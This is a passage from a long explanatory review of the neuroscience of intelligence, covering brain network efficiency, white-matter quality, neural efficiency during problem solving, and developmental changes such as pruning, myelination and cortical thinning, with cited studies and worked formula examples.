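The scan result may also be fragile. *General Microstructure Factor Analysis of Diffusion MRI in Gray-Matter Predicts Cognitive Scores* (Brito, Cabeen and Laidlaw, 2025) analysed about a thousand people from the Human Connectome Project. It combined the measurements from 68 cortical regions into one score for fibre density and another for the spread of fibre directions. Neither score was clearly related to performance on any of seven cognitive tests. This is only a partial check, because none of the seven was the kind of reasoning test that Genç and colleagues used, and both teams drew on the same project. The scans are also harder to interpret in grey matter than in white, because the cortex is thin and nearby fluid can distort the signal. A more direct test would be to scan surgical patients with this method before their operations, then trace the dendrites in the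 tissue surgeons remove.

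## Do people with better-connected brains score higher?

People whose long-distance fibres are in better condition score slightly higher on intelligence tests, and brain size explains little of this. The evidence that intelligence depends on how efficiently the whole brain works as a single network is much weaker. Almost all the evidence compares different people at one point in time, so it cannot show what happens when one person's connections improve.

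### From a circuit to the whole brain

In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 brain-imaging studies and proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory (P-FIT), which attributes differences in intelligence to areas mainly in the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, and above all to communication between the frontal and parietal areas. Buchanan and colleagues note that the review relied on small samples and included very little diffusion MRI, so it had little evidence about the fibres connecting these areas. Later work also linked *g* to regions outside P-FIT, including the thalamus and the insula, a fold of cortex hidden at the side of the brain.

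Barbey's *Network Neuroscience Theory of Human Intelligence* (2017) extended the idea to the layout and dynamics of the whole brain's network. The theory separates crystallized intelligence, using knowledge a person already has, from fluid intelligence, solving unfamiliar problems. Recalling a familiar word should require only activity patterns that the brain reaches easily, mostly through strong, short connections. Solving a new kind of puzzle should require patterns that are harder to reach, and weak, long-range connections should help the brain reach them. In the University of Illinois' *Study: Network neuroscience theory best predictor of intelligence* (2022), one of the researchers explains that weak connections have "fewer neural linkages" but make problem-solving more flexible.

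Both are theories of integration, but they differ in how much of the brain has to be integrated. If Barbey is right, two brains with the same number of neurons could differ in intelligence because their neurons are connected in different overall patterns.

### Measuring a network

To test such ideas, researchers treat the brain as a network of regions joined by links. In a structural network, a link is a bundle of nerve fibres traced with diffusion MRI. In a functional network, a link is a correlation between the activity of two regions over time, usually recorded while the person lies in the scanner without doing a task. Neither kind of link directly measures the information that passes between regions.

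Global efficiency is high when the paths between regions are short. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, give the standard definition:

*E* = the average of 1/*d* over all pairs of regions

Here *d* is the length of the shortest path between two regions. Suppose four regions form a chain, A–B–C–D. Three pairs are one step apart, two pairs are two steps apart, and A and D are three steps apart, so *E* = (3 × 1 + 2 × 1/2 + 1/3) / 6 ≈ 0.72. Adding a link between A and D turns the chain into a ring and raises *E* to 0.83. When links differ in strength, a strong link counts as a short step.

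A small-world network combines short paths with high clustering, which means that a region's neighbours also tend to be neighbours of each other. Metzen's team measured this combination with small-world propensity:

φ = 1 − √((Δ<sub>C</sub>² + Δ<sub>L</sub>²) / 2)

Δ<sub>C</sub> is the shortfall in clustering compared with a regular lattice, and Δ<sub>L</sub> is the excess in path length compared with a random network. Both are fractions of the gap between the lattice and the random network. A brain with a shortfall of 0.3 and an excess of 0.4 would have a φ of about 0.65, and a perfect small world would have a φ of 1.

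The participation coefficient measures how evenly a single region's links spread over the brain's modules, which are groups of closely connected regions. It is 0 if all the links stay within one module, 0.5 if they divide equally between two, and about 0.86 if they divide equally among seven.

Modal control, or modal controllability, is a measure from engineering. Researchers model how activity spreads along the brain's connections, then calculate how well an input to one region could push the whole brain into states that take a lot of energy to reach. Average controllability is the equivalent for states that take little energy. Researchers calculate both from the model and don't test them by stimulating the region.

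### Two studies of the same volunteers

Early evidence linking global efficiency to intelligence came from very small samples. One of the first studies, with 19 people, found that those with higher IQs had shorter paths in their functional networks. In a sample that size, only correlations stronger than about 0.46 are statistically significant, so the study could report either a large effect or none. Studies of 29 people, 54 people and 1,096 Human Connectome Project participants found no relation between IQ and global efficiency.

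Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues (2026), in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome*, revived the idea with a different method. They tested Barbey's theory, with Barbey as senior author, in 831 young adults from the same project, combining diffusion MRI and resting-state fMRI in one model of each brain's connections. They found that *g* involved many networks and relied on weak, long-range links. It was also associated with high modal control in certain regions and a more small-world network overall. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, reports that whole-brain models predicted *g* better than models of any one network. The team checked its findings in a separate sample of 145 people.

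Molloy, Taxali and colleagues (2025), in *Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics Are Robustly and Reproducibly Linked*, came to the opposite conclusion about whole-brain measures. They analysed resting-state fMRI from 5,937 children in the American Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, and then from 847 adults in the Human Connectome Project. Neither global efficiency nor small-worldness was meaningfully related to general ability. According to Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, even a model that combined all nine whole-brain measures barely predicted ability. Yet 15 of 16 regional measures were related to ability in the children. The strongest was within-module degree, or how strongly a region connects to the rest of its module.

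Differences in which adults were sampled cannot explain the disagreement. Both samples, of 831 and 847 people, came from the 1,206 people whose data the Human Connectome Project released, so at least 472 people must have been in both.

A more likely explanation is that the studies measured different kinds of link. In a functional network, two regions may correlate because a third sends signals to both. The network then shows a direct link that doesn't exist in the brain, so a short path may not be a route that any signal takes. Wilcox's team included the physical fibres, which makes path length more meaningful. But brain size may also have affected their measurements, since tracing software finds more fibres in larger brains, and people with larger brains score slightly higher.

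A single number for the whole brain can also hide opposite effects. In Molloy's data, higher ability was associated with strong local connections in the temporal poles and the cerebellum, but with weak ones in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. A child with strong local connections in the temporal poles and weak ones in the striatum could therefore have the same brain-wide average as a child with the reverse pattern, even though only the first child's pattern is associated with higher ability.

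The two teams agree that the connections related to ability are spread widely. In Molloy's study, the model that predicted best used every connection, more than 87,000, and the regional measures kept 36 to 39% of its predictive power. A model that uses every connection can predict scores from particular connections even if no general principle, such as small-worldness, describes them. Successful prediction from the whole brain is therefore not evidence that higher scorers have more efficient brains.

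Metzen and colleagues also found no relation between *g* and global efficiency or small-world propensity after controlling for brain volume, in four datasets with more than 2,000 people in total. Across all the Human Connectome Project scans, the correlations were -0.02 and 0.01. With about 1,000 people, a true correlation above 0.1 would be very unlikely to produce figures so close to zero. However, they pruned each person's network to get the most efficiency for the least wiring, which may have hidden a relation by evening out the differences they were looking for. Molloy's results make this explanation less likely.

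The regional results are harder to reconcile. Metzen's team searched four datasets for regions whose efficiency or clustering was associated with *g*, and no region appeared in all four. Even repeated scans of the same people had at most 7% of the identified regions in common. Some disagreement is expected because the search method tends to choose almost arbitrarily among similar regions. But the regions it picked in one dataset mostly failed to predict *g* in the others. Molloy's sample of children was far larger and the strongest measure was a different one, so the regional relation is probably real, though it is not yet clear which regions matter most.

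More integration does not always go with higher scores. Di Plinio, Perrucci and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic brain mapping of cognitive abilities*, describe the integration that helps as selective. They found lower cognitive scores in people with more integration in the default mode network, which is most active when the mind wanders, and in the limbic network, which is involved in emotion.

### Weak links and control

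Another analysis of the Human Connectome Project, *Overlooked weak structural connections support human cognition under nonlinear connectome scaling* (2025), gives some support to the claim about weak links. It used an exponent, β, to set how much a link's influence grows with its number of streamlines. A link with 10,000 streamlines counts 1,000 times as much as a link with 10 when β is 1, but only about 32 times as much when β is 0.5. In 999 people, weak links predicted both general ability and memory. However, tracing software is most likely to detect links falsely when they are weak. Random errors would not predict test scores, but errors that vary with brain size or head movement could.

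On Barbey's theory, modal controllability should mainly predict fluid intelligence, and average controllability should mainly predict crystallized intelligence. *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* (Ng, Feusner and Hawco, 2026) compared these two measures with each other and with node strength, the sum of a region's connection weights, in 945 participants in the Human Connectome Project. The two measures predicted both abilities about equally well, and neither did significantly better than node strength.

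The measures overlap partly for mathematical reasons. Ng and his co-authors cite a proof that, under the standard formula, modal controllability is equivalent to the sum of a region's squared connection weights. Within any one region, the measures correlated only moderately across people, so they are not interchangeable in practice. But Wilcox's result for modal controllability may mostly reflect how strongly certain regions connect, so it is only weak evidence that more intelligent people's brains move more easily into hard-to-reach states.

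In the same study, measures computed from functional connections that changed from moment to moment explained 12 to 13 percentage points more of the variance in *g* than the same measures computed from physical wiring. How regions coordinate over seconds may therefore reveal more about ability than the fibres between them. But the difference could also arise because fibre tracing is inaccurate, or because momentary activity reflects things like tiredness that also correlate with test scores.

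### Brain size or better fibres?

The closest test of size against integration comes from Buchanan and colleagues, who looked only at physical wiring. They mapped 818 fibre connections among 85 brain regions in adults from UK Biobank and two smaller Scottish studies. They measured each connection's streamline count and two indicators of fibre quality, fractional anisotropy and mean diffusivity (for which lower is better).

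Here global efficiency was associated with *g*, whichever of the three properties the team used. Across the whole-brain measures and the three groups of people, the median association was 0.18 for streamline count, 0.13 for fractional anisotropy and -0.08 for mean diffusivity, in standard deviations of *g* per standard deviation of the measure. This seems to contradict the results from brain activity, but the more efficient networks may just have stronger links rather than a better layout. Doubling the strength of every link halves the length of every path and so doubles global efficiency, without changing the pattern of links. Global efficiency was also highly correlated with average link strength in these data.

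People with stronger links may, in turn, simply have larger brains. Correcting for volume reduced the regional association between streamline count and *g* from 0.10 to 0.03, but the interpretation depends on why larger brains have more streamlines. The correction removes an error if the software draws more streamlines simply because it has more room, but it removes a real effect if larger brains have more long-distance fibres and those fibres are how size raises *g*. Buchanan and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but they cannot tell from their data which is right.

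They combined all 818 connections into one score and tested it on 18,642 UK Biobank members whose data had not been used to build it. The score based on streamline counts correlated with *g* at about 0.26. In an earlier UK Biobank analysis, brain volume alone correlated with *g* at 0.28, so the connection counts predicted *g* no better than brain volume did.

The correlations between fibre quality and *g* were weaker, at roughly 0.13 to 0.18, but brain volume can account for less than 0.03 of either. This is because fibre quality is almost unrelated to volume (|*r*| < 0.10), and volume correlates with *g* at about 0.28 (0.10 × 0.28 = 0.028). Fibre quality shares about 2 or 3% of its variance with *g*, mostly independently of brain size, while brain volume shares about 8%. Both percentages would probably be higher with better tests than UK Biobank's.

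However, part of this evidence concerns how well intelligence is preserved rather than how it grows. Nearly all the participants were over 45, and the association between mean diffusivity and *g* was stronger at older ages in 71 of the 85 regions. The association between fractional anisotropy and *g* also strengthened with age, though less. White matter deteriorates with age, so some people may score higher because their fibres have lasted better.

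The connections related to *g* ran through every lobe, which fits Barbey's theory better than a narrow parieto-frontal circuit. They made up 40 to 53% of the connections in the network, depending on the property measured. Among them, connections within a hemisphere outnumbered those between hemispheres by more than four to one, but the ratio was almost four to one in the whole network. The study could not properly test the claim about weak links, because the team kept only the connections that appeared most consistently across people.

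### While people solve problems

Most of the functional evidence comes from scans of people at rest. Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing*, instead scanned 67 young adults while they solved Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern. In four regions, two frontal and two parietal, better performers had a higher participation coefficient, which means that the region's links were spread more evenly over the brain's networks. The correlations with scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.48. The total strength of a region's links was not significantly related to scores in any region.

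The data don't justify the team's conclusion that the diversity of a region's connections matters more than their overall strength. The highest correlations for total strength were 0.25 to 0.31, and with 67 people a true correlation of 0.4 could easily produce either set of results. The four regions also had the strongest correlations of the 200, so these are probably overestimates.

The results give P-FIT some support, because the participation coefficient was more closely related to scores in P-FIT regions than elsewhere in the cortex. Jung, one of the theory's two originators, was a co-author. But these regions connected more widely to networks beyond the parieto-frontal circuit, which is closer to what Barbey proposed. The findings may therefore reconcile the two theories, with frontal and parietal areas acting as hubs for the whole brain.

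The participation coefficient can be unstable. *Revealing Structural Brain-Cognition Relationships in Children* linked regions with similar anatomy, and its correlation between IQ and the average coefficient changed in size and even direction with the number of links kept. Thiele's team got similar results whether it kept 40, 50 or 60% of the links, and it used a fixed set of modules, which removes one source of instability. But it had no second sample to repeat the test on.

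The team also used scalp electrodes to record the brain's electrical activity in 131 other people as they solved the same kind of puzzle. Higher scorers had more complex signals at slower timescales, and Thiele and colleagues inferred that their brains communicated more flexibly over long distances. The electrodes didn't measure distance, so this inference assumes that slow signals come from long-range communication.

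### How much cortex a network covers

Besides having better-connected regions, a brain could have more of its cortex assigned to the networks that matter most for reasoning, which would be a form of recruitment. Keller, Pines and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Functional Brain Network Topography Predicts Individual Differences in Youth Cognition*, tested this in 6,972 children aged 9 and 10 from the ABCD study. Standard brain maps put the borders between networks in the same place for everyone, but Keller's team mapped 17 networks separately for each child, using the child's own brain activity, and then measured how much cortex each network covered.

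In both halves of the sample, children with more cortex in any of three fronto-parietal networks had higher general cognitive scores, while those with more cortex in one network for movement and touch had lower scores. The team then trained a model on the full layout of the networks in one half and tested it on the other. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.41 or 0.45, depending on which half the team used for training. That is 17 to 20% of the variance, well above the roughly 6% shared by brain volume and IQ, although the model has an advantage because it uses thousands of measurements rather than one.

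The finding suggests that a brain of a given size can be more capable if its cortex is divided differently among networks. But it does not clearly distinguish recruitment from integration, because a patch of cortex counts as part of a network when its activity rises and falls with the rest of that network. A large fronto-parietal network could mean that more tissue has taken on its function, or that neighbouring tissue is more closely coordinated with it. The children were all about the same age, so the result does not show that a network expands as a child becomes more capable.

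### Family circumstances

Keller's main models adjusted for age, sex, family membership and head movement, but not for income or neighbourhood, which could matter a great deal. *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (Marek, Donohue and colleagues, 2025) compared brain connectivity in the same ABCD study with 649 characteristics of the children and their surroundings. Of the 40 characteristics most strongly related to resting-state connectivity, 37 were socioeconomic. Scores on the cognitive tests ranked 59th.

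Children from better-off backgrounds scored higher on the tests (*r* = 0.31), so socioeconomic status could produce a correlation between connectivity and ability even if neither affects the other. When Marek and colleagues adjusted for socioeconomic status, the associations between the brain and IQ shrank by 40%. When they analyzed only children from higher-status backgrounds, they could not detect any association.

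One possible explanation is that poorer children may sleep less and experience more stress, which would alter their brain activity in the scanner. The connections related to socioeconomic status were mainly in sensory and motor cortex. Their pattern closely matched the one for sleep duration (*r* = 0.86) and was also similar to the one for IQ (*r* = 0.72), but it did not resemble the patterns of activity that cognitive tasks produce. If this explanation is right, some brain differences that appear to reflect intelligence actually reflect how rested a child is.

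Adjusting for socioeconomic status can also remove too much. Parents' abilities affect their income, and parents pass some of those abilities to their children through genes and upbringing, so part of the 40% could be a real relation between brain and ability. Restricting the sample to children from similar backgrounds also makes any correlation harder to detect, because their scores differ less. But in the reverse test, which included only higher-scoring children, the association between the brain and socioeconomic status remained strong. This counts against the narrower range of scores as the full explanation.

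Other data suggest that background accounts for much of the prediction but not all of it. *Explainable Deep Learning of Resting-State Functional Connectomes Reveals Network Biomarkers* (2026) compared predictions of adolescents' crystallized intelligence with and without brain data. Demographic and scanning details alone explained 17.5% of the variance, about half of the 33.6% explained once the connectome was added. The remaining half could still include effects of family circumstances that the demographic details missed.

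Socioeconomic status may also confound the white matter findings. Buchanan and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and scanner, but not for socioeconomic status. Marek's team found the same socioeconomic pattern of connectivity in 32,572 UK Biobank adults, but studied brain activity and cortical thickness rather than fibres. It is therefore unknown how much of the link between fibre quality and *g* would remain after adjusting for socioeconomic status.

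## Do capable brains use more or less of themselves on hard problems?

People with higher intelligence scores sometimes show less brain activity than others when everyone solves the same fairly easy problem. This difference may disappear when each person gets problems that are hard for them. The differences are also small, and more capable people show higher activity in some brain regions and lower activity in others. These findings concern how much of the brain people recruit during the seconds or minutes a problem takes, so they are only weak evidence about how a brain becomes more capable.

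### Less glucose, higher scores

In 1988 Richard Haier and colleagues measured how much glucose the brain used while people solved abstract reasoning problems. They used positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer through the body. Better reasoners used less glucose. The correlations between scores and glucose use ranged from -0.48 to -0.84 across brain areas, according to Dunst, Benedek and colleagues (2014), in *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands*. But only eight men did the reasoning task, and in a sample that small a correlation of -0.48 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.89 to 0.34.

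The result led to the neural efficiency hypothesis, which holds that more intelligent people show less brain activation on the same task. *Investigating Neural Efficiency in the Visuo-Spatial Domain* (Lipp, Benedek and colleagues, 2012) describes a narrower version that soon followed, in which more intelligent people concentrate their brain activity in the areas a task needs, while less intelligent people activate their brains more widely. On this version, a capable brain could be just as active as any other in the areas the task needs.

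In 2009 Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink reviewed 54 studies of the neural efficiency hypothesis. Twenty-nine supported it, 16 supported it only under certain conditions and nine found the opposite. This count gives small and large studies equal weight and leaves out unpublished results. They concluded that the hypothesis needed a limit. As Neubauer, Wammerl and colleagues (2017) restate it in *The influence of transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) on fluid intelligence*, efficiency appears on tasks of low to moderate difficulty, while very able people may use more of their cortex on very difficult tasks.

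Dunst and colleagues cite several studies that fit this revision. In one, high performers' activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex rose as the task got harder, while low performers' activity started higher and barely rose. A common explanation is that people who expect to fail put in less effort. If so, low activation could mean either that a problem is easy or that the person has given up.

The revised hypothesis is hard to refute because it fits a difference in either direction unless researchers set the boundary between "moderate" and "very difficult" problems beforehand. The same problem may also be moderate for one person and very difficult for another.

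### Problems matched to the person

Dunst and colleagues designed their experiment to separate ability from difficulty. From 298 people who had taken an intelligence test, they selected a lower-scoring group with an average IQ of 93 and a higher-scoring group with an average of 123. Both groups completed number series in an fMRI scanner:

- Easy: 25, 28, 27, 30, 29, 32, ? (answer: 31)
- Medium: 16, 10, 15, 30, 24, 29, ? (answer: 58)
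- Hard: 32, 34, 16, 38, 8, 42, ? (answer: 4)

The lower-scoring group got the easy and medium problems, and the higher-scoring group got the medium and hard ones. The team chose the problems so that each group would solve about 80% of its easier set and 50% of its harder set. Both groups did worse than planned on their easier sets, but their scores were similar, so the matching worked.

| Group | Easy | Medium | Hard |
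|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring (28 people) | 62% solved, 24 seconds | 48% solved, 31 seconds | not given |
| Higher-scoring (30 people) | not given | 68% solved, 26 seconds | 45% solved, 31 seconds |

In most earlier studies everyone did the same problems, so higher scorers found them easier. Any difference in brain activity could have come from their ability or from the lower demands on them. In this study, the medium problems allow the same comparison as in earlier work. Comparing the groups on their respective easier sets, or on their respective harder sets, keeps the demands roughly equal.

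On the medium problems, the right insula was more active in the lower-scoring group, and no region was more active in the higher-scoring group. When the problems were equally hard for both groups, Dunst and colleagues found no difference in activity anywhere in the brain. They concluded that neural efficiency reflects how hard a task is for the person doing it.

The study's evidence is weaker than its design. The insula result passed only a lenient statistical threshold and would not have passed a standard correction for testing the whole brain. With groups of 28 and 30 people, the margin of error in any one region is about half a standard deviation, so the matched comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The team also didn't directly test whether the group difference was larger on the medium problems than on the matched ones.

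The insula result also depends on the control task, in which people watched a row of zeros and pressed a button when the digits changed. The insula helps detect sudden events, and in both groups it was less active during the number series than during this task, with a larger drop in the higher scorers. *Evidence of Conjoint Activation of the Anterior Insular and Cingulate Cortices* (Engström, Karlsson and colleagues, 2015) gives some independent support for a link with effort. In 31 young adults, those with poorer working memory activated the front of the right insula and the anterior cingulate cortex more as a memory task got harder.

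In 1995, Gerald Larson and colleagues got a different result when they used PET to scan people repeating digits backwards, with lists matched to each person's ability. On the harder lists, glucose use rose in the more able group and fell in the average group. Dunst and colleagues suggest that the scanning method or the task could explain the conflict. They also note that Larson's lists were easier than their own tasks, with target success rates of 90% and 75%. But if able people use more of their brains only when a task is very difficult, the rise should have appeared in Dunst's study rather than in Larson's.

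If Dunst and colleagues are right, the higher scorers solved harder problems with about the same amount of brain activity. That would not explain why those problems were no harder for them. Their brain regions might exchange information better, or those regions might contain more neurons.

### Larger samples

Most large studies use the n-back task, in which people watch a series of items and respond when the current one matches the one *n* steps earlier. The 2-back version requires constant updating of memory. In the 0-back version, people only recognise a fixed target, so subtracting brain activity during the 0-back from activity during the 2-back isolates the part due to working memory.

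Takeuchi, Taki and colleagues scanned 1,235 young adults on both versions in *General intelligence is associated with working memory-related brain activity* and compared brain activity with scores on Raven's matrices. Even in the regions where the two were significantly related, the correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.16, so activity accounted for 1 to 3% of the variance in scores. Repeated n-back scans of the same person agree only moderately, with a reliability of about 0.5. Correcting for this would raise a correlation of 0.16 to about 0.23, still far below Haier's figures.

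Higher scorers mostly showed more activity in prefrontal areas and less in parietal ones, the reverse of what Takeuchi and colleagues had expected. The pre-supplementary motor area, a frontal region involved in planning sequences, was more active in higher scorers during the 2-back. Many of the other differences lay at the edges of networks, which the team took as a sign that higher scorers' networks cover slightly more cortex.

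People got over 99% of the answers right, so the study cannot test what happens on hard problems. The team also adjusted for speed and accuracy, which may have removed part of the relation with intelligence.

Some of the differences were in the default mode network, whose regions become less active during a task. Parts of this network quietened less in higher scorers. Lipp and colleagues found the same in 40 adolescents who mentally rotated arrows. Intelligence was unrelated to activity in any of the eight regions that the task activated, but higher scorers showed a smaller drop in one default mode region (*r* = 0.41). Takeuchi's team suggests that the task demanded less of higher scorers. Another possibility is that default mode regions contribute to reasoning. Thiele and colleagues found four regions whose more varied connections went with better puzzle-solving, and all four belong to this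 network.

Whole-brain patterns predict ability much better than single regions do. Sripada, Angstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a “treadmill test” for cognition*, trained a model on activity maps from 967 members of the Human Connectome Project and tested it on people left out of the training data. When the model used the difference in activity between the 2-back and 0-back tasks, its predictions correlated with actual general ability at 0.50, or 25% of the variance. The model combined 75 patterns of activity, so it could add up many weak relations, both positive and negative. The tasks that most raised frontal and parietal activity and most lowered default mode activity gave the best predictions.

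A demanding mental task could show higher scorers activating their brains either more or less than lower scorers, much as a treadmill shows that a fit person's heart beats more slowly at a given speed and can also sustain a higher speed. Such a task also reveals differences in coordination. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Improved estimation of general cognitive ability and its neural correlates*, scanned 683 Chinese adults and found that connectivity during an n-back task predicted general ability better than connectivity at rest did.

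In children, better performance seems to go with more brain activity. In *Behavioral and neural signatures of working memory in childhood*, Rosenberg, Martinez and colleagues (2020) used data from 11,537 children aged 9 to 11. Children with more frontal and parietal activity during a 2-back task did better on a working-memory test outside the scanner. Activity related to emotion, rewards or stopping a response was not linked to performance on that test, so the extra activity did not simply reflect alertness. However, children who could not follow the 2-back may have stopped trying.

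### How much the network changes

A brain may also need to reorganise its connections when it moves from rest to a task. Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Brain Network Reconfiguration is Inversely Associated with Human Intelligence*, measured this in 812 members of the Human Connectome Project, who rested and then did seven tasks. For each state the team calculated the functional connections among 200 cortical regions. It then compared pairs of states using the cosine distance:

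*D* = 1 − Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / (√Σ*x*ᵢ² × √Σ*y*ᵢ²)

Here *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the strengths of the same connection in the two states. If two connections have strengths of 3 and 4 at rest and 4 and 3 during a task, *D* is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If both double, to 6 and 8, *D* is 0. *D* therefore measures change in the pattern of connections, not in their overall strength.

People with higher *g* showed less change in their brain networks, both between rest and the tasks and between one task and another (the correlation was -0.23 for each). In two Dutch samples of 138 and 184 people, the correlations ranged from -0.23 to -0.32. The researchers interpret this as evidence that more intelligent people's networks are already close to what many tasks require, which would be a form of integration.

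The size of the relation depends on which connections the analysis includes. The main results used only connections related to intelligence. To avoid circular reasoning, the team selected these connections using nine tenths of the sample and applied them to the remaining tenth. With all connections included, the correlation weakened to -0.12, which accounts for about 1.4% of the variance.

Everyone did the same tasks, so higher scorers may have needed to change less because the tasks were easier for them. Dunst's design was meant to solve this problem. However, one of the seven tasks only required people to move their fingers, toes and tongue, and it contributed about as much to the relation as most of the others, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

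Other results suggest that less change is not always better. Soreq, Violante and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences*, trained a classifier to identify from a person's brain network which of 12 tests they were taking. It was right 74% of the time (chance was 8.3%). It was more accurate for people who performed better. PsyPost's *Scientists identify distinct neural dynamics linked to general intelligence* reports a study in which higher scorers' brains changed less between similar states but more between very different ones.

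Smaller changes can be easier to recognise if they are more consistent. Suppose the distance between two task states is 20% smaller in higher scorers, but random variation around each state is 40% smaller. Relative to that variation, the distance is then a third larger (0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33). High scorers may therefore make more precise adjustments, though nobody has shown that this explains both sets of results.

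### Extra recruitment in old age

Older adults often activate regions that younger adults use less for the same task, especially in the frontal lobes. According to the compensation hypothesis, this extra recruitment makes up for decline elsewhere in the brain. But the task may be harder for older people, as the medium problems were for Dunst's lower-scoring group. Ageing could also make brain activity less selective, so that more regions become active without improving performance.

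One way to distinguish these explanations is to test whether the extra activity carries useful information. Alexa Morcom and Richard Henson did this in 2018 with memory tasks in two samples of more than 100 adults of different ages. Prefrontal activity increased with age, but its pattern added no information about the task beyond what regions further back already carried, which is evidence against compensation.

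Ethan Knights and colleagues later found a better candidate for helpful extra recruitment in 223 adults who solved reasoning puzzles. Hard puzzles raised activity in the cuneus, a visual area at the back of the brain, more in older people and more in better performers. In older people, this activity was also more likely to add information that the usual problem-solving regions did not provide. Extra recruitment may therefore help in some brain regions and not in others. Both studies compared people of different ages, so neither shows that any individual began to recruit more as their brain declined.

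The finding about network change also holds in older adults. *Differential spatial working memory–related functional network reconfiguration in young and older adults* reports that in both age groups, people whose networks changed less between rest and a spatial memory task performed better. This does not rule out compensation, because an older adult who performs well might recruit one additional region while keeping most of the network stable.

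### Does "efficiency" explain anything?

In 2015 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack argued that calling a brain efficient because it activates less only restates the finding. An engine is efficient if it does the same work with less fuel, and we can measure both. Most studies of neural efficiency measure neither the brain's total energy use nor the computation it performs.

A person might show lower activation because they perform the same computation with less energy, use a simpler strategy, finish sooner, or start from a higher baseline. For example, if one brain's energy use rises from 100 to 104 units during a task and another's rises from 102 to 105, the second shows less activation but uses more energy. Takeuchi and colleagues mention a higher baseline as a possible explanation for their own results.

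Researchers also use "efficiency" to describe different patterns of brain activity. In Neubauer's 2017 experiment, 20 people received 15 minutes of weak alternating current over the left parietal cortex in one session and a brief sham version in another. They solved an average of 9.1 difficult matrix puzzles after the real stimulation and 7.9 after the sham. Activity fell in several areas outside those the puzzles normally activate, which the team tentatively called induced efficiency. However, only nine people improved, there was no benefit on a paper-folding test, and the brain results were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Takeuchi's higher scorers showed smaller drops in such areas, which can also be called efficiency if it means the task demanded less of them.

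To compare energy use, researchers would need to measure oxygen or glucose use directly, at rest as well as during the task, because Epp and colleagues showed that the fMRI signal can rise where oxygen use falls. They would also need to calculate the energy used per problem solved. On Dunst's medium-difficulty problems, the higher scorers were faster and more accurate. If both groups' brains used energy at the same rate, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the higher scorers would have used about 43% less energy per correct answer. They could therefore be more efficient even if activation at any given moment were the same in both groups.

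PET comes closer to measuring energy, but a typical glucose scan averages over about half an hour and cannot show what the energy was used for. To find out, researchers could test how accurately brain activity patterns represent the numbers and rules in a problem, and check that people use the same strategy. If higher scorers represented the information equally well with less energy, their brains could accurately be called efficient. If they represented it better with the same energy, their advantage would come from integration rather than from using less of the brain.

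## What changes in the brain as children grow and people practise?

By age six a child's brain has reached about 95% of its adult volume, but the child's reasoning is far from adult. In 2023 Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues combined test results from more than 10,000 people aged 8 to 35. Executive function, which includes planning, working memory and self-control, improved fastest between 10 and 15 and reached adult levels at 18 to 20. IQ scores don't show this growth because each child is scored relative to others of the same age. A girl whose IQ is 100 at both six and 16 reasons much better at 16.

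Growth in brain volume can therefore explain only a small part of the improvement after age six. Over the same years the brain loses many synapses, insulates its long-distance fibres and reorganises its network. Adults who practise a skill also improve without growing a larger brain, though researchers disagree about whether small areas of cortex expand for a few weeks during practice.

### Pruning, thinning and myelination

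A young child's cortex contains many more synapses than it will keep. The surplus is removed in a process called pruning, and brain activity influences which synapses survive. In 2011 Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues examined prefrontal tissue from 32 people who had died at ages from birth to 91. They counted dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. Spines were two to three times as dense in children as in adults, and their density kept falling through the twenties.

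Children's reasoning improves while their prefrontal cortex loses synapses, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more connections mean more ability. Pruning may not be the cause of the improvement, since children are also learning and strengthening the synapses that remain. Pruning may also save energy, because synapses use most of the cortex's supply.

Myelination makes signals faster. A signal takes 100 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain at 1 metre per second, and 10 milliseconds at 10 metres per second. Myelin adds material but no neurons, so it mainly improves integration.

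Myelination also takes decades. Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025), in *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, cite studies in which white matter volume and fractional anisotropy peaked at around age 29. Within the cortex, *Waves of Maturation and Senescence in Micro-structural MRI Markers* reports that a marker of myelin levelled off at about age 37. The regions that took longest to myelinate were hubs with connections to many other regions, located in the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes.

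On MRI scans, the cortex becomes thinner during later childhood and adolescence. Both pruning and myelin growth can produce this thinning, so it doesn't measure pruning alone. As the deepest layers of cortex gain myelin, they look more like white matter on a scan, so the software places the border between grey and white matter further out. In 2019 Vaidehi Natu and colleagues found that myelination accounted for at least some of the apparent thinning in children's visual cortex. The age at which thickness peaks is also uncertain. Mousley and her co-authors cite a study that put it at about seven, while growth charts that Bethlehem and others published in 2022, based on more than 120,000 scans, put it before age two.

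### Cortical thickness and IQ

In 2006 Philip Shaw and colleagues reported on brain scans of 307 children and adolescents, many of whom were scanned several times as they grew. At about age seven, the children with the highest IQs (above 120) tended to have a thinner cortex than the others. Their cortex then thickened until they were 11 or 12 and thinned quickly afterwards. In children with average IQs, the cortex was thickest at about eight. The difference was clearest in the prefrontal cortex. Shaw's team concluded that intelligence depends more on how the cortex changes than on how thick it is at any one age.

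In 2015 Hugo Schnack and colleagues followed 504 people and found that ten-year-olds with higher IQs had a slightly thinner cortex, which also thinned faster. By age 42 the relation had reversed, and people with higher IQs had a thicker cortex. The ten-year-olds with higher IQs also had a larger cortical surface, which fits the weak relation between brain size and test scores in adults.

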